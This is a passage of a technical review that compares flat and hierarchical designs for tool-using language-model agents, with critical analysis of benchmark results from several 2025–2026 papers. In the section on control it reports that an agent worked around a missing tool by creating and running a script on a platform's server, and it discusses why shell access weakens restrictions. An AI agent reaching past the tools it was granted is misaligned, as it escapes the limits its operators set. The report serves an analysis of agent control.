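Bechard and colleagues' agents differed in what they could do as well as in how they did it. Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) tried to hold abilities constant in *The Devil Is in the Interface* by giving coding agents six interfaces that allowed roughly the same operations. Three models each attempted 65 software repairs ten times per interface. The starting point was a shell alone. One variant added small tools for searching, viewing and editing files, and another replaced the shell with Python, so the agent wrote a program at each step.

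Each model's average success was similar across interfaces. The interfaces differed more in reliability, which Xu and colleagues measured as the chance that several attempts at the same repair all succeed. The table shows this chance for nine attempts.

| Model | Shell only | Shell and small tools | Python only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 2.0% | 9.4% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.6% | 28.0% | 24.9% |
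| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.2% | 28.3% | 25.2% |

The small tools helped the weakest model most, probably because they prevented malformed commands and broken edits. They made the two stronger models only slightly more reliable, and less efficient because they split operations that those models would otherwise have combined in one shell command into more turns. Python cut steps by 41.6% and tokens by 56.3% compared with the shell, because the agent could put several operations into one program, but it did not make any model more reliable.

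Fewer steps do not guarantee fewer errors. A program that performs five operations counts as one step, but the planner still has to write all five correctly. A composite tool that a developer has already tested removes those decisions, whereas a general interface for running programs only packs them into fewer turns, and the planner cannot see each result before it writes the next operation.

### A shorter list and a larger action space

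A general interface shortens the list of tools but makes the action space, the set of possible calls, much larger. If each of the office assistant's 200 tools accepted 2,000 sets of arguments, the assistant could make 400,000 different calls. A shell tool accepts any text as its argument, and there are about 10¹⁹⁸ possible strings of 100 ordinary keyboard characters. Most of these strings are not working commands, but the ones that work still far outnumber the 400,000 calls.

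In Bechard and colleagues' comparison, agents with a shell or a general request tool did more than twice as well overall as agents with fixed tools in most cases, and nearly as well as or better than browser agents, even though their action spaces were the largest. The models had probably seen many commands and web requests in training, so they could write a suitable one without choosing it from a list. The first premise in the argument for hierarchy, that a larger action space makes choices worse, is therefore a poor guide when "action space" has its formal meaning. The number of similar tools on the list and whether the list covers the task are better predictors of how often a planner will go wrong.

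The larger action space matters more for control. A planner with a fixed set of tools can do only what those tools allow, which limits the damage from a mistake. If the planner has a shell, a developer cannot easily block one kind of request and allow another, because a single command can reach the platform's whole programming interface. Bechard and colleagues recommend restricting the agent's account, for example by giving it read-only access when the agent only needs to look things up. Narrow tools don't guarantee control either. On 12 ServiceNow tasks, the MCP agent got around a missing tool by creating a script on the platform's server and running it there.

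## Delegating groups of tools to sub-agents

Unlike a composite tool, a sub-agent can adapt to what it finds, because a second model reads each result before choosing the next call. But delegation reduces errors only if sub-agents are more accurate per call than a flat planner and hand-offs rarely fail.

### How HTAA wraps tools

Huang and colleagues developed HTAA with DiDi, the company behind China's largest ride-hailing platform. DiDi has to keep the places on its map correct, since a shop may have moved or its listing may be out of date. Staff used to check these places with map applications, web searches, online reviews and phone calls. HTAA gives the work to a planner and several sub-agents, which the developers set up in four steps:

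1. A language model scores every tool. It gives high scores to tools that planners call often, that matter most to the task or that planners tend to misuse.
2. Tools that score below a threshold stay on the planner's list as ordinary tools.
3. The developers sort the others into groups with similar functions.
4. They wrap each group as one sub-agent, in which GPT-5.2 calls the group's tools and returns a short combined answer.

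For a group of tools $\mathcal{G}_k$, the sub-agent returns

$$a_k(x) = \text{Agg}(\{t(x) : t \in \mathcal{G}_k\}),$$

where $x$ is the planner's request, $t(x)$ is one tool's result, and $\text{Agg}$ merges and summarizes the results. The formula sends the same request to every tool in the group. This suits several sources of information about one shop, whose reports largely repeat each other. It doesn't suit the office assistant's calendar tools, because the assistant can't reserve a room until it knows the meeting time. The paper's text gives sub-agents more freedom than the formula does, and lets them decide the order of their calls.

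HTAA's groups therefore differ from the office assistant's sub-agents, which each handle one product. HTAA's rule would group the ten products' `search` tools under one sub-agent, which would query all of them. No model would have to tell the ten apart, so the planner's list would have 45 fewer confusable pairs, but some of the searches would be unnecessary.

Huang and colleagues keep simple, predictable tools outside the groups because a sub-agent would only make them slower and less consistent. For example, a second model would not improve a tool that fetches a calendar entry by its identifier.

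### Training examples built from known answers

A planner that works with sub-agents sees their summaries instead of the raw results, so Huang and colleagues trained one to work from summaries. DiDi had past tasks with verified answers, but no records of a model solving them with tools. The usual way to produce such records is to let a model attempt each task many times and keep the successful runs. Untrained models rarely succeeded at these tasks, so most runs would have been discarded.

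The researchers instead gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 each task with its correct answer and asked it to justify the answer with tools, which produced a sequence of calls that led to that answer. Gemini 3 Flash then rewrote the reasoning to read as if the model had solved the task without knowing the answer, leaving the calls and their results unchanged. The researchers collected 5,342 trajectories this way and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate 5,075 of them.

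Rewriting the reasoning may not remove every trace of the answer. For example, a model that knows a restaurant has moved to River Street can include the street in its first search, and the rewritten trajectory would keep that search. A planner trained on it could learn to make searches that only someone who knew the answer would think of. Huang and colleagues left the calls unchanged because those calls already led to correct results and changing them might have introduced noise.

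Training changed only the planner. The sub-agents stayed frozen, so their behavior did not shift while the planner was learning to use them.

### What wrapping did to accuracy

Huang and colleagues tested six untrained planners and their trained one, each with both the flat and the wrapped toolset. The first test is DiDi's own map task. The second, Extended BFCL, has 200 tasks that the researchers built from the simulated environments of a public function-calling benchmark, with an average of 9.4 rounds of calls per task.

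| Planner | Map task, flat | Map task, wrapped | Extended BFCL, flat | Extended BFCL, wrapped | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.9% | 35.1% | 70.5% | 71.0% | −51% |
| GPT-4o | 29.8% | 31.8% | 58.5% | 61.0% | −45% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 34.9% | 34.9% | 39.0% | 39.5% | −34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 32.3% | 33.8% | 36.0% | 39.0% | −41% |
| ToolACE-2-8B | 24.5% | 32.9% | 26.0% | 36.0% | −15% |
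| xLAM-2-8B | 20.7% | 20.5% | 47.0% | 48.5% | −25% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 50.7% | 53.9% | not tested | not tested | not reported |

Training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the map task by 18 points without any sub-agents. Wrapping the tools in sub-agents added 1.5 points before training and 3.2 after it, so at most 1.7 points, or 11 tasks, could come from learning to work with them. The planner seems mainly to have learned how to check places on a map, although Huang and colleagues attribute its success after training to better coordination with the sub-agents.

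The 18-point gain may be too high. Huang and colleagues describe a dataset of more than 700 tasks, with nine-tenths for training and one-tenth for testing, but their percentages fit a test set of 657 tasks. They may have stated the ratio backwards. If the test set includes tasks from the training set, the trained planner was trained on some of the answers. This would not affect the results for the untrained planners.

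Among those planners, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ToolACE gained the most on the map task, 13 and 8 points respectively. Both had started well below GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen3-8B, but with wrapped tools all five scored between 32% and 35%. Only xLAM, which had the lowest flat score, stayed near 21%. Claude's flat score was surprisingly ten points below that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Claude was far ahead on Extended BFCL, so something specific to the map task held it back.

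The convergence could also come from the model inside the sub-agents. With wrapped tools, GPT-5.2 called the tools and summarized the results for every planner, while a flat planner did this itself. The comparison therefore changes both the structure of the system and the strength of the model doing part of the work. In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the planner fixed and found that accuracy rose with the size of the model behind the sub-agents. They did not report a test of GPT-5.2 as a flat planner, which would have shown how much the structure adds.

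Several of the smaller gains could be due to chance, because every score comes from a single run. On Extended BFCL, one task is worth half a point, so Claude and DeepSeek each gained one task and xLAM gained three. Only ToolACE made a large gain, of 20 tasks. On the map task, GPT-4o gained 13 tasks out of 657 and the untrained Qwen3-8B gained 10.

The results also differ by type of map problem. Wrapping helped six of the seven planners detect places with incorrect details, but five of the seven did slightly worse on outdated records, by one to six tasks out of 151. This may be because whether a record is outdated often depends on a date, which a summary can easily leave out. The differences are too small to confirm this explanation, but Huang and colleagues list the loss of detailed intermediate information as a limitation of HTAA.

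Token use fell for every planner, by 15% to 51%. This supports the efficiency argument, since the planner no longer reads several overlapping reports on the same place. But GPT-5.2 still has to read them, and the paper does not say whether the reported count includes the sub-agents' tokens. If it covers only the planner's tokens, total use could have risen.

The map task has just over 15 tools, so none of this shows whether wrapping would help a planner that struggles with a list of 200 tools.

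### What the deployment figures measure

DiDi uses HTAA to process tens of thousands of map checks a day. Huang and colleagues report that fixed rules automated 30% of this work and HTAA automates 84.5%. The number of staff needed fell to 81.25% of the original with the rules and to 18.75% with HTAA, which would fit a team of 16 shrinking to 13 and then to 3.

These figures show that the system took over most of the work, but they do not measure how often its decisions were right. The best version of HTAA was right on only 53.9% of the offline test, so the automation rate cannot be used as a measure of accuracy. The comparison also does not include a flat planner. A flat planner with the same training scored three points lower offline and might have automated nearly as much.

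### A planner that only writes questions

*Agent-as-Tool* (Zhang, 2025) uses the simplest form of delegation, with one planner, one sub-agent and one tool. The planner, Qwen2.5-7B, reasons about a question and writes sub-questions in plain language. The sub-agent, GPT-4o-mini, searches the web as often as it needs to and returns a structured summary. With only one tool, there is no tool list to shorten, so any benefit must come from keeping raw search results away from the planner.

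Zhang trained the planner by reinforcement learning on only 180 questions, with 12 attempts at each. A correctly formatted answer received a score for its overlap with the reference answer, and a badly formatted one lost two points. Zhang excluded the sub-agent's text from the training signal, so the planner was neither rewarded nor penalized for it.

Answering the test questions requires finding several facts in sequence. The table compares the trained system with the sub-agent working alone and with Search-R1, a flat model trained to search and read raw results itself. In each cell, the first figure is the share of answers that match the reference answer exactly, and the second is the share that contain it.

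| Test | Sub-agent alone | Search-R1 | Planner and sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 51.2%, 62.4% | 58.4%, 72.0% | 63.2%, 75.2% |
| HotpotQA | 32.4%, 59.4% | 47.2%, 64.2% | 37.2%, 57.4% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 35.0%, 69.4% | 52.4%, 68.0% | 44.6%, 70.0% |
| MuSiQue | 16.0%, 29.4% | 20.8%, 28.6% | 18.4%, 29.8% |

The system with two models did best on Bamboogle. The percentages there fit a test of 125 questions, so its lead over Search-R1 in exact answers is only six questions. On the other three tests, Search-R1 scored 2 to 10 points higher on exact answers. By the looser measure, GPT-4o-mini alone did about as well as the whole system on those three tests, so the planner mainly made the wording of answers more precise there.

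Training the planner raised exact-match scores by an average of 2.5 points, with no change to the sub-agent, GPT-4o-mini. Before training, the planner often passed on the whole question almost unchanged. Afterward, it split the question into smaller requests, sending one for the first fact and, after receiving the answer, another for the second.

### When a planner asks for what its executor cannot do

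A planner can write subtasks that sound sensible but don't match the available tools. *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Yang, Long and Chang, 2026) calls this misalignment between the planner and the executor, the model that calls the tools. A subtask can be too broad for any single tool, or so detailed that it spells out steps a tool already handles.

The planner can also leave out important details. In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to add migraines to a medical profile and supplies a username and password. An untrained planner wrote the subtask "Update the user's medical profile with the new symptom." This omitted the password that the tool required, so the executor made one up and the call failed. The office assistant would have the same problem if its planner asked the calendar sub-agent to "set up the meeting" without naming the customer.

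Their method, CAHL, trains both models together. The planner writes a complete plan at the start, and the executor carries out each subtask and adjusts the arguments as results come in. The planner's reward has two parts, one for including the argument values the task needs and one for how closely the executor's calls match the correct sequence:

$$R_h = R_{(h,\text{param})} + R_{(h,\text{exe})}.$$

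A well-written plan earns little reward if it leads the executor to make the wrong calls. The executor gets separate rewards for valid formatting, arguments that fit the tool's schema, and correct tool choices and values.

Yang and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B for both roles and compared several versions on two function-calling benchmarks.

| Version | BFCL | API-Bank |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained to call tools, no planner | 57.0% | 61.8% |
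| Planner trained, executor frozen | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Executor trained, planner frozen | 53.3% | 73.0% |
| Both trained | 61.1% | 75.5% |
| Both trained, but executor used alone | 59.2% | 73.4% |

Training only the planner, as Huang and colleagues did, produced a system that scored 6.7 points below a single trained model on BFCL. The frozen executor in that test was an untrained 7-billion-parameter model, while HTAA's frozen sub-agents ran on GPT-5.2. A planner can adapt to a weak executor by writing simpler subtasks, but it cannot make the executor call tools correctly.

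The last row supports hierarchy less than the method's title suggests, because the executor kept most of the gain without the planner, which added only about two points on each benchmark. On BFCL's multi-turn conversations, where planning should matter most, the executor did better alone (20.5% against 18.8%). But on API-Bank's hardest tasks, which chain several dependent calls, the planner raised accuracy from 55.0% to 62.6%. Most tasks in these benchmarks need only one or two calls, so they require little planning.

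On 150 single-turn tasks from API-Bank, 17% of the joint system's calls were invalid, compared with 30% for the single trained model. The joint system was slower, though, taking 13.2 seconds for a multi-turn task instead of 7.8.

### Keeping a planner and its sub-agents matched

Developers who buy access to a commercial model usually cannot train it, and joint training is expensive even for open models. Many researchers therefore freeze the sub-agents and train only the planner. *E3-Orch* (2026) treats the sub-agents as part of the planner's environment and scores the planner on task success, cost, and whether its plans can be carried out. The survey *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes AgentFlow, which trains the planner and leaves its tool caller, verifier and answer writer mostly unchanged. A planner can also learn by imitation, as in HTAA, and *AOrchestra* (2026) describes fine-tuning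 one on expert examples of delegation.

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) avoids the mismatch by using one model in every role. An agent hands subtasks to new copies of itself, which can delegate in turn, and training updates all the copies together. The model that writes an instruction has therefore also learned to carry out such instructions.

Feedback is scarce whichever models the researchers train. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) points out that a planner normally gets a sub-agent's output only when the sub-agent finishes, often after dozens of steps, and gets feedback on the whole task only after several such rounds. If the office assistant invites the wrong customer, researchers can't tell from the final failure whether the planner wrote a vague instruction or the database sub-agent opened the wrong record.

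Assigning credit is even harder in longer runs. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found that academic studies mostly use runs of 10 to 100 steps. The Chinese company Moonshot reports that its trained planner, Kimi K2.5, directs up to 100 sub-agents over as many as 1,500 steps. Its reward has separate terms for useful parallel work and for finishing subtasks, in addition to the final outcome.

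A planner trained with one set of sub-agents may not work well with another. To address this, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration*, never show the planner which sub-agents it has. The planner first divides the task without any information about them. A separate program, the matcher, then gives it six numbers for each subtask that describe how well the available sub-agents could handle it. The planner uses these numbers to choose how to do the subtask, for example with one sub-agent or with several whose answers it combines. The matcher then picks the sub-agents.

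To make its estimates, the matcher has each sub-agent attempt a fixed set of test problems once. The estimated suitability of sub-agent $w$ for subtask $s$ is

$$\hat{u}_w(s) = \sum_j \alpha_j(s)\, o_{w,j},$$

where $o_{w,j}$ is 1 if the sub-agent solved problem $j$ and 0 if it did not, and $\alpha_j(s)$ gives more weight to problems that resemble the subtask. A new sub-agent only has to take the test. Wu and Lu report that their system remained effective with an entirely new set of sub-agents, without retraining.

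These sub-agents are different language models, not specialists with different tools. A developer applying the idea to an office assistant that gains an eleventh product would need test problems that use that product's tools. The matcher could then detect a weak sub-agent before the planner relied on it.

Many applications use planners that have no special training for the application's sub-agents. How well that works varies by model. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that delegation helped most open models on office-style tasks, but raised costs and worsened results for the closed models in the study.

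### Dividing a task along a tree of tools

Yang and colleagues' planner learned from experience what its executor could do, whereas *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the planner that information while it works. *TaReD* organizes the 457 tools of AppWorld, a simulated environment with nine applications, into a tree. An AI coding agent drew up the categories from the tools' documentation, without seeing any test tasks, and a program assembled the tree, which has 137 categories and the tools as leaves.

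The planner starts at the root and opens only the branches that look relevant. Once it has identified roughly which capabilities are available, it divides the task into stages that fit them. It works through the stages in order and divides any that are still too complex. It loads a tool's full definition only just before calling the tool. On average, it was given descriptions of about 34 tools (7.4%) and full definitions of about 11 (2.5%).

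The system passes results between stages as stored values. If the first stage finds a contract's expiry date, the system saves the database result under a reference and gives the calendar stage the date itself rather than a sentence about the contract. This avoids the summary that worried Huang and colleagues, but the planner still has to recognize that the calendar stage needs the date.

Mao and colleagues compared TaReD with three other designs on AppWorld's hardest tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna throughout. The other designs chose a subset of tools at the start and could not change it later.

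| Design | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete plan first, then execution | 29.3% |
| Recursive division when a direct attempt fails | 46.7% |
| One sequential loop (ReAct) | 51.3% |
| TaReD | 69.3% |

The reported gain of up to 40 points is over the weakest design, while the gain over the sequential loop is 18 points. The other recursive design did slightly worse than the loop, so dividing a task into parts did not help by itself.

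A second experiment kept TaReD's recursive division and changed only how the planner learned about tools.

| What the planner could see | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| A fixed subset, chosen at the start | 51.3% |
| Short descriptions of all 457 tools | 52.0% |
| A subset that it could extend by searching the documentation | 58.7% |
| The tree, opened branch by branch | 69.3% |

With the same model and recursive method, the planner's completion rate was 17 percentage points lower when it saw all 457 tool descriptions than when it explored the tree. This is some of the best evidence that a long tool list hurts a recent model, because it compares hundreds of tools with a shorter view of the same set on whole tasks. Length may not explain the whole gap, since the tree also shows which tools belong together and where one stage of the task could end. The percentages are consistent with a test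 of 150 tasks, which would make the gap about 26 tasks, with one run per setting.

The fixed subset instead left out a needed tool on 12% of tasks, which accounts for about a quarter of that design's failures.

TaReD divides a task into a tree of subtasks, but one controller moves through the whole tree, makes every call and keeps the results, so there is no second model that could misread an instruction. Its results support organizing tools by capability and dividing the task to match, but they do not show that separate sub-agents would do better. Exploring the tree also takes extra time. To avoid repeating steps, Mao and colleagues cache what the planner has already read, which makes its context longer.

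### A lower level without a model

The lower level of a hierarchy can also be ordinary software. *NaviAgent* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the planner four possible actions: answer the user, ask for clarification, retrieve a chain of tools, or run one. A graph links each tool to the tools that can use its output as input, with stronger links where past calls succeeded. When the planner asks for a chain, a search through the graph assembles one. If a tool fails, the search can substitute an equivalent tool or find another route.

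They added the two parts to a standard sequential agent separately, with DeepSeek-V3 as the planner and tasks from ToolBench.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Sequential agent | 34.5% |
| Two-level design only | 42.4% |
| Tool graph only | 45.7% |
| Both | 53.4% |

The separate gains from the two parts add up almost exactly to their combined gain, so neither part seems to depend on the other. Part of the two-level design's gain may come from letting the planner ask for clarification, which is unrelated to the number of tools. With a better search method, the full system reached 55.2%. On 50 live web services it completed 64.6% of tasks, 12 percentage points more than the best competing method. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to judge success in both tests.

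The graph depends on records of past calls, as TRACER's tree of call sequences does. Unlike a sub-agent, it cannot misunderstand an instruction, but it also cannot adapt to an unusual request.

### Too many sub-agents

A planner with hundreds of sub-agents must again choose from a long list. *Team of Thoughts* (Wong, Zhang et al., 2026) studies this situation with whole language models as the sub-agents. For each problem, a planner picks several models, reads their answers and writes its own. It chooses the models using short profiles of their strengths, which the researchers produce from a calibration test.

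The system solved 85.9% of the problems in MBPP+, a programming test, at the first attempt when it had seven models to choose from and called two at a time. The best single model solved 84.4%. The researchers then offered the planner between 10 and 100 models and had it call either two or eight of them. They also measured agreement, the share of problems on which the two models picked in one setting were among the eight picked in the other.

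| Models available | Correct, two called | Correct, eight called | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.7% | 75.0% | 91% |
| 25 | 82.8% | 60.3% | 92% |
| 50 | 82.4% | 54.8% | 62% |
| 75 | 82.5% | 63.7% | 75% |
| 100 | 82.5% | 61.4% | 71% |

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, the planner seems to have had more trouble combining eight answers than choosing from a long list of sub-agents. With two calls, accuracy barely changed between 10 and 100 sub-agents. With eight calls, the largest drop came between 10 and 25 sub-agents, where agreement was still above 90%. Wong and colleagues instead conclude that a long list overloads the planner, because agreement falls once it has 50 or more sub-agents to choose from.

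Accuracy with two calls also stayed close to the 82.4% that GPT-5 mini, the planner for programming tasks, achieved alone. Choosing among 100 sub-agents may have done no harm because the sub-agents' answers made little difference.

The trouble with eight answers could come partly from the experiment's settings. The planner had a context window of 16,384 tokens, and each sub-agent could use up to 4,096, so eight long answers would not have fit. They would fit in a window of a million tokens.

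The same caution applies to their test of what a sub-agent should return. When the planner received each model's full reasoning as well as its answer, accuracy fell from 95.3% to 78.7% on competition mathematics and from 85.9% to 80.9% on MBPP+. Wong and colleagues attribute this to distracting or mistaken steps in the reasoning. But on the mathematics problems, a sub-agent could use up to 20,000 tokens, more than the planner's entire window, so some of the loss may have come from reasoning too long for the planner to read in full.

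## Flat and delegated designs compared under matched conditions

In the HTAA tests, GPT-5.2 ran the sub-agents whichever planner was in charge, so the tests changed the model as well as the structure. A fair test of delegation gives the flat and delegating planners the same model, tools, prompts and amount of computation. If the amount of computation differs, a system of several models may perform better simply because it uses more.

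On reasoning questions, comparisons with matched computation mostly favor single agents. Tran and Kiela gave single models and several kinds of multi-agent system equal budgets of reasoning tokens, using models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families. On questions that require linking several facts, the single models did as well or better. *PACE* cites an audit of 23 models in which debate between models often did no better than a simple majority vote. However, debating and answering reasoning questions are quite different from delegating tool calls. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 in seven configurations on ten benchmarks and found gains on some tasks and losses on others, but the configurations used different numbers of tokens.

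### Five designs on six benchmarks

The largest matched comparison on tasks with tools comes from Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT. They tested 260 configurations, combining five designs with up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One design was a single agent that made every call itself. The other four used several agents:

- in the independent design, agents worked on the task separately, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them;
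- in the centralized design, a planner directed three sub-agents over several rounds and combined their findings;
- in the decentralized design, three agents debated as equals;
- the hybrid design added some discussion between sub-agents to the centralized one.

The centralized design most closely resembles a planner that calls sub-agents as tools. The table compares its results with the single agent's, averaged over the models.

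| Benchmark | Tools | Single agent | Centralized | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 5 | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 3 | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 16 | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 7 | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 2 | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
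| Crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 4 | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

Averaged over the six benchmarks, the single agent succeeded 45.5% of the time and the centralized design about 44%. The centralized design scored 28 points higher than the single agent on financial analysis but 29 points lower on crafting.

Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to how easily each task divides. A financial question may need company filings, news about regulation and an assessment of a merger's effect on operations. Three sub-agents can research these separately, while the single agent tended to work through them in sequence without much depth. Crafting an item in Minecraft can take three steps: look up the recipe, move the materials, craft. The planner still divided the work among three sub-agents, though only the third did anything necessary. The first was given the recipe and the second the inventory,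 which every agent could already see.

The office assistant's contract-renewal task is more like crafting, because its later calls depend on earlier ones. A request to compare five customers' renewal terms could be divided more like the financial questions.

Equal computation also puts delegation at a disadvantage it may not have in practice. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every design. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the centralized design 27.7, which left about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and about 170 for the centralized design. A developer willing to pay more could give sub-agents more reasoning tokens. It is also unclear how closely the designs matched, because the single agent could take at most 10 turns, while three sub-agents could take 45 in total, with up to three turns each in up to five rounds.

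### Do more tools make delegation worse?

Kim and colleagues conclude that tasks with many tools suffer more from the cost of coordination. Their evidence is a regression, an equation that predicts each configuration's success rate from 19 terms, including the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents. One term multiplies the number of tools by the design's efficiency, defined as

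$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\text{success rate}}{\text{turns taken} \,/\, \text{turns taken by a single agent}}.$$

The single agent's efficiency was 0.466. The centralized design succeeded about as often but took 3.8 times as many turns, so its efficiency was 0.120. The coefficient on the combined term is −0.096 (p = 0.002), so chance alone would rarely produce a pattern this strong.

The negative sign does not fit their conclusion well, because it means that high efficiency predicts a lower success rate as the number of tools grows. Since the single agent is the most efficient design, this term by itself lowers its predicted success on tasks with many tools. Another term, which combines tools with the extra turns a design takes, points in the direction they suggest, but it is small and could be chance (p = 0.211). In their own worked example for a task with 16 tools, they recommend the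 decentralized design, which scored 66.4% on the office benchmark, compared with 62.9% for the single agent.

Each benchmark also has one fixed number of tools, so the 260 configurations provide only six tool counts. Any other difference between the benchmarks could produce the same pattern. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value rose from 0.002 to 0.205, and they describe the result as a direction rather than a confirmed effect. The centralized design's raw scores do not follow that direction. It roughly tied on the benchmark with 16 tools and lost most on those with two and four.

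No benchmark had more than 16 tools, less than a tenth of the office assistant's 200. The sub-agents had the same tools as the single agent, so the study tests whether dividing the work helps when the choice of tools stays the same. It cannot show whether specialists with 20 tools each would do better than a planner with 200.

The equation as a whole accounts for only about 37% of the variation among configurations held back from the fitting. A simpler version, with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, accounts for 36%, so detailed measures of coordination add little. Kim and colleagues also report that their method picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations on the same benchmarks. It did less well on three newer models. The equation predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three, but either the centralized or the decentralized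 design did better each time.

### The threshold near 45%

The finding from this study that is easiest to apply is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. The figure comes from the same regression. The predicted benefit of more agents is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236 \times P,$$

where $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The benefit is zero when $P$ is 0.170, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

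A weak single agent leaves more room for improvement, so some effect of this kind is plausible, but the threshold's exact position is uncertain. The estimate of 0.040 is too small to tell apart from zero (p = 0.487), and changing it would shift the threshold. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding because the effect of the single agent's score survives their stricter statistical checks. But that effect is positive, so a model that does well alone tends to do well in every design. The term that makes additional agents less useful as the score rises has a p-value of 0.105 under the check that accounts for there being only six benchmarks.

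They also tested the threshold on 16 pairs of a model and a benchmark, covering software repairs and command-line tasks, and report that the results matched it in 94% of them, or 15 of 16. Comparing the single agent with the best of the four multi-agent designs gives that count, but the best of four noisy scores will often beat a single score by luck. Considered on its own, the centralized design did worse than the single agent in all seven cases where the single agent scored 45% or more. In the nine cases below that, it did better in five, tied in two and did worse in two. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so one task changes it by five percentage points.

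Chance can also make a threshold appear where none exists. If a single agent gets lucky on a small set of tasks, its score is too high, and a second system will probably look worse. If it is unlucky, the second system will probably look better. Measuring the single agent twice, then using one score to sort the cases and the other to calculate the gain, would remove this effect.

### What the error figures measure

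Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and the centralized design by 4.4, compared with 1.0 for a single agent. The 4.4 cannot be a ratio of failure rates, because the single agent already failed on more than half of the tasks.

The error figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' transcripts. Kim and colleagues also compare rates of failed tasks, which were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for the multi-agent designs as for a single agent. Alongside the error figures, they list average success rates of 46.6% for the single agent, 37.0% for independent agents and 46.3% for the centralized design. These rates imply that independent agents failed about 1.18 times as often as the single agent, and the centralized design 1.01 times as often.

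The gap in error amplification between 17.2 and 4.4 supports having a planner that compares the sub-agents' reports, because the independent design had no such step. It favors one kind of multi-agent system over another, but a flat planner avoids both levels of amplification. In the regression, error amplification did not reliably predict success on its own either (p = 0.658).

### When delegation repairs a bad habit

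*Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar threshold but a better explanation for it. The study tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that require finding answers in files, databases, documents and web pages. The flat version was one agent with all the tools. In the delegated version, a planner without tools assigned subtasks to specialists for files, Python code, database queries, and web and document search. A verifier, another instance of the model, accepted each result or sent it back. Both versions used the same model in every role and had the same tools and limits on steps and calls.

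The seven models fell into three groups by how they behaved as flat agents. One group, the investigators, usually examined the data before answering. Premature answerers often replied without using a tool, although their instructions told them to calculate answers from the data. Early stoppers used tools but often gave up or repeated themselves.

| Group | Models | Change in accuracy with delegation | Cost compared with the flat agent |
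|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | −5.0 points | 1.7 times |
| Premature answerers | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | +22.8 points | 4.0 times |
| Early stoppers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | +1.8 points | 2.3 times |

Across 35 model-benchmark pairs, delegation lowered accuracy in 13 of the 17 where the flat agent scored above 45%, with an average loss of 4.7 points across all 17. It raised accuracy in 17 of the other 18, by an average of 14 points. The flat agent's score does not fully explain the effect of delegation. GPT-5.5 started at 21% and gained 35 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash started at 25% and gained less than one. Sourati and colleagues attribute this difference to behavior, since GPT-5.5 often did not look at the data and Gemini did.

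Delegation used many more model calls, so the comparison included controls to test whether extra calls alone could produce the gain. One version of the flat GPT-5.5 agent had to take an action before it could answer. Another also had to make as many calls as the delegated system had made on the same task.

| Benchmark | Flat agent | Must act before answering | Must also make as many calls | Delegated |
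|---|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | 22% | 40% | 38% | 73% |
| HybridDeepResearch | 8% | 22% | 25% | 53% |
| FDABench, multiple choice | 3% | 6% | 6% | 40% |

The forced versions closed 7% to 37% of the gap. They typically took one action and then repeated an answer until the system let them stop. In 50% to 86% of runs, it was the answer they had given before looking. Sourati and colleagues conclude that the delegated version helped because its planner requested specific evidence and its specialists had to return it.

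Turning on reasoning, which is off by default in GPT-5.4, helped that model more than delegation did. At the medium reasoning setting, the flat agent's accuracy rose from 37% to 72% on KramaBench and from 8% to 43% on HybridDeepResearch, at about the same cost as delegation. Without reasoning, the best of the model's eight configurations, including delegated ones, reached 63% and 23%. More reasoning did not reliably help GPT-5.5, which still answered 78% of KramaBench tasks without a tool at the high setting. Developers could therefore get some of the benefit that delegation gives weak flat agents by changing the reasoning setting, without adding sub-agents.

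### How delegation hurt the strongest models

The three investigators lost accuracy mainly on tasks that connect a database with documents and web searches, where it fell by 6 to 12 points. Accuracy did not fall on tasks within a set of files or a single database. Losing information between specialists would produce this pattern, because the tasks that lost accuracy were the ones that needed several specialists.

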